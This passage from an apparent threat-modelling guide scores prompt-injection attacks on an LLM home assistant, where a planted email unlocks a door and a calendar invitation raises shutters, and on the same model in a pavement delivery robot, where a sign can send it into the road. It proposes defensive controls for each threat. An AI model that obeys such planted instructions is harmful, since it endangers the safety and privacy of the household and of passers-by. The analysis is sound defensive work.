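| **A stranger's email unlocks the door** | 3, 2, 2, 2, 3, 2 | 2.33, likely | Critical (safety) | Very high |
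| **A former partner's invitation raises the shutters** | 3, 2, 2, 2, 3, 2 | 2.33, likely | Critical (privacy) | Very high |
| **The nephew plants a false preference and the oven comes on** | 3, 2, 2, 2, 3, 1 | 2.17, likely | Critical (safety) | Very high |
| **The assistant mistakes the daughter's game for a request and turns on the oven** | No attacker | Once a year, likely | Critical (safety) | Very high |
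| **A leaflet in the hall unlocks the door** | 3, 2, 2, 0, 2, 1 | 1.67, moderately likely | Critical (safety) | High |
| **An altered recipe page overheats the oven** | 3, 1, 1, 3, 1, 1 | 1.67, moderately likely | Severe (safety) | High |

Paul's scores show that the scale is designed for outside attackers. An attacker who needs the user's password would normally get 1 for knowledge, but Paul gets 3 because he chose the password. His "very likely" rating means only that he could easily carry out the attack, not that he is inclined to.

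In the daughter's game, she pretends to run a bakery, and the assistant takes "put the oven on" literally. There is no attacker, so the six factors don't apply. The mistake is listed as likely in the table, on the assumption that it happens once a year. A real household could record such mistakes and use their actual frequency instead.

### The email threat in full

The stranger sends Nadia an email containing planted instructions. That evening she asks the assistant for her new messages, and when she thanks it, it follows the instructions and unlocks the door. The calendar attack used an invitation to raise the shutters in much the same way, but it is an inference that the method would also work with an email and a lock.

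The attacker needs a laptop (3), a graduate's computing skills (2), Nadia's email address (2) and less than a day to prepare (3). Nadia only has to do something people often do (2). Opportunity gets 2 rather than 3 because the door opens when she happens to speak to the assistant, and someone has to be outside at that moment to use it.

(3 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 ≈ 2.33

Paul considers four controls. He turns on a filter for incoming email because it might catch the message, but the attacker can reword the text, so he doesn't lower the score. Voice recognition wouldn't help, since the voice is Nadia's.

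Paul rejects a spoken PIN, although it looks like the obvious choice given Google's and Amazon's rules and would stop a stranger who didn't know the number. His system, Home Assistant, includes the conversation so far in the prompt. If Nadia says the PIN to let the cleaner in and then asks about her email, the model has both the PIN and the instructions a stranger planted in the email, which could include using the PIN. Visitors might also overhear the PIN.

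Paul decides to take the lock off the list of exposed devices and instead expose a script that can lock the door but not unlock it, so Nadia can still lock up from bed. The cleaner gets a code for the keypad by the door. He also searches his automations for anything else that unlocks the door, such as a rule that depends on a plug or a lamp.

The family can no longer open the door by voice when their hands are full. This is a small loss, because otherwise anyone who could email Nadia might be able to open it.

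To unlock the door through the assistant, an attacker would now have to trick Paul into changing the settings. That still takes only a laptop (3), but it needs more expertise (1), a rarer opportunity (1), Paul's password or the equivalent (1), weeks of preparation (1) and a lot of cooperation from him (0).

(3 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 6 ≈ 1.17

The attack is now unlikely, and the risk falls from very high to medium. As in the Gemini study, one more point on any score would raise the risk to high. Paul should therefore recheck the list whenever he adds a device or script, especially since some owners have found devices on it that they never chose.

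### Controls for the other threats

| Threat | Main control | New likelihood | New impact | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Vacuum's camera** | A sliding cover over the lens | 3.00, very likely | Moderate | High |
| **Voice through the window, email or leaflet** | The model can't unlock the door | 1.17, unlikely | Critical | Medium |
| **Invitation** | Confirmation on a phone screen, and a net curtain | 1.67, moderately likely | Moderate | Medium |
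| **False preference** | A button on the oven | 2.00, likely | Minor | Medium |
| **Daughter's game** | A button on the oven | Once a year, likely | Minor | Medium |
| **Recipe page** | A button on the oven | 1.67, moderately likely | Minor | Low |

Removing the model's control of the lock addresses three threats at once, because the model then can't open it, whether the instructions came from a window, an email or the hall floor.

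Paul adds a rule that the assistant must ask for approval on a phone screen before moving the shutters if the conversation contains an email or an invitation. He assumes that a busy parent might sometimes approve an attacker's request, so he doesn't score the rule very highly. The net curtain is cheaper and more dependable because it hides the room even when the shutters are up.

The oven has a setting that lets the assistant choose a temperature but won't start heating until somebody presses a button on the front. With this setting on, the attack can't heat the oven by itself. The likelihood score for the false preference still falls only from 2.17 to 2.00, because the score is a mean and the easy steps keep it high. The impact falls much further, because the person pressing the button will be standing at the oven and will probably notice the tray. A spoken confirmation wouldn't stop the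 daughter's game, because she would say "yes".

Paul remains the highest risk. The cover lets Nadia block the camera without his password, and this vacuum navigates by laser, so it can still clean with the camera covered. But Paul can see when the vacuum ran and where it stopped, which may tell him when she was at home. A second administrator account would let her read the logs and remove his access. He could delete the account, though she would probably notice. If she is afraid of him, she may not be able to use any of these controls, and she may be safer with a vacuum that has no camera.

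With Gemini, the three door threats would mostly disappear from the first table, unless Paul had added a workaround with a plug. The threats to the shutters and the oven would remain, since Google doesn't require a PIN for either.

### The same model on a pavement

Suppose a company puts the same model in a robot that delivers parcels along pavements. The robot has wheels, cameras, a microphone and a locked compartment that holds several customers' parcels. It receives an address and a delivery note for each order. It has no mailbox, calendar or long-term memory, and it takes commands from the company's server over a wireless link. The scores below are again illustrative and apply before the company adds any controls.

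| Threat | Scores | Likelihood | Impact | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A sign sends the robot into the road** | 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 3 | 2.67, very likely | Critical (safety) | Critical |
| **The robot misjudges a crossing** | No attacker | Four times a week across the fleet, very likely | Critical (safety) | Critical |
| **A shouted false warning stops the robot, and it blocks the pavement** | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.00, very likely | Severe (safety) | Very high |
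| **A customer's delivery note opens the compartment early** | 3, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 2.83, very likely | Moderate (financial) | High |
| **An intruder alters commands on the wireless link** | 2, 1, 2, 0, 1, 3 | 1.50, moderately likely | Critical (safety) | High |

The threats from the invitation, the false preference, the recipe page and the email no longer apply, because the robot has none of those sources. The delivery note partly replaces the email, since a stranger can write in it. Paul's threat doesn't apply either, because nobody lives with the robot. An employee could still misuse its cameras to follow someone in the street, and a full analysis would need a row for that.

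Written instructions move from near the bottom of the table to the top for the robot on the pavement, because anyone can put a sign in front of its camera at any time and no user has to ask it anything. In the flat, the leaflet could work only if the vacuum got stuck in the right place and somebody asked about it.

Speech stays near the top, but its effect changes. In the flat, a stranger could get a door opened by speaking. On the street, a false warning can make the robot stop where a wheelchair user has to go into the road to get past it.

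The threat without an attacker also rises, mainly because there are more robots. Suppose each one crosses 60 roads a day and misjudges one crossing in 10,000. Each robot would then make about two mistakes a year, and a fleet of 100 would make about 219, or roughly four a week. Most would hurt nobody. A family might never see a pattern in one odd event a year, but the company will have plenty of cases to study and can't reasonably call them rare.

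The company can reuse one control from the flat. Customers can open the compartment with a code on a keypad, so the model never needs permission to open it. But the company can't take the wheels away from a delivery robot, and registering voices is pointless when the robot mostly meets strangers. The robot needs separate brakes that stop it at the kerb whatever the model has read, and software that refuses any destination except the one in the signed order. A false warning can still stop the robot, so the company also needs to alert a person when a robot has stood still for more than a minute, and to have somebody close enough to move it.
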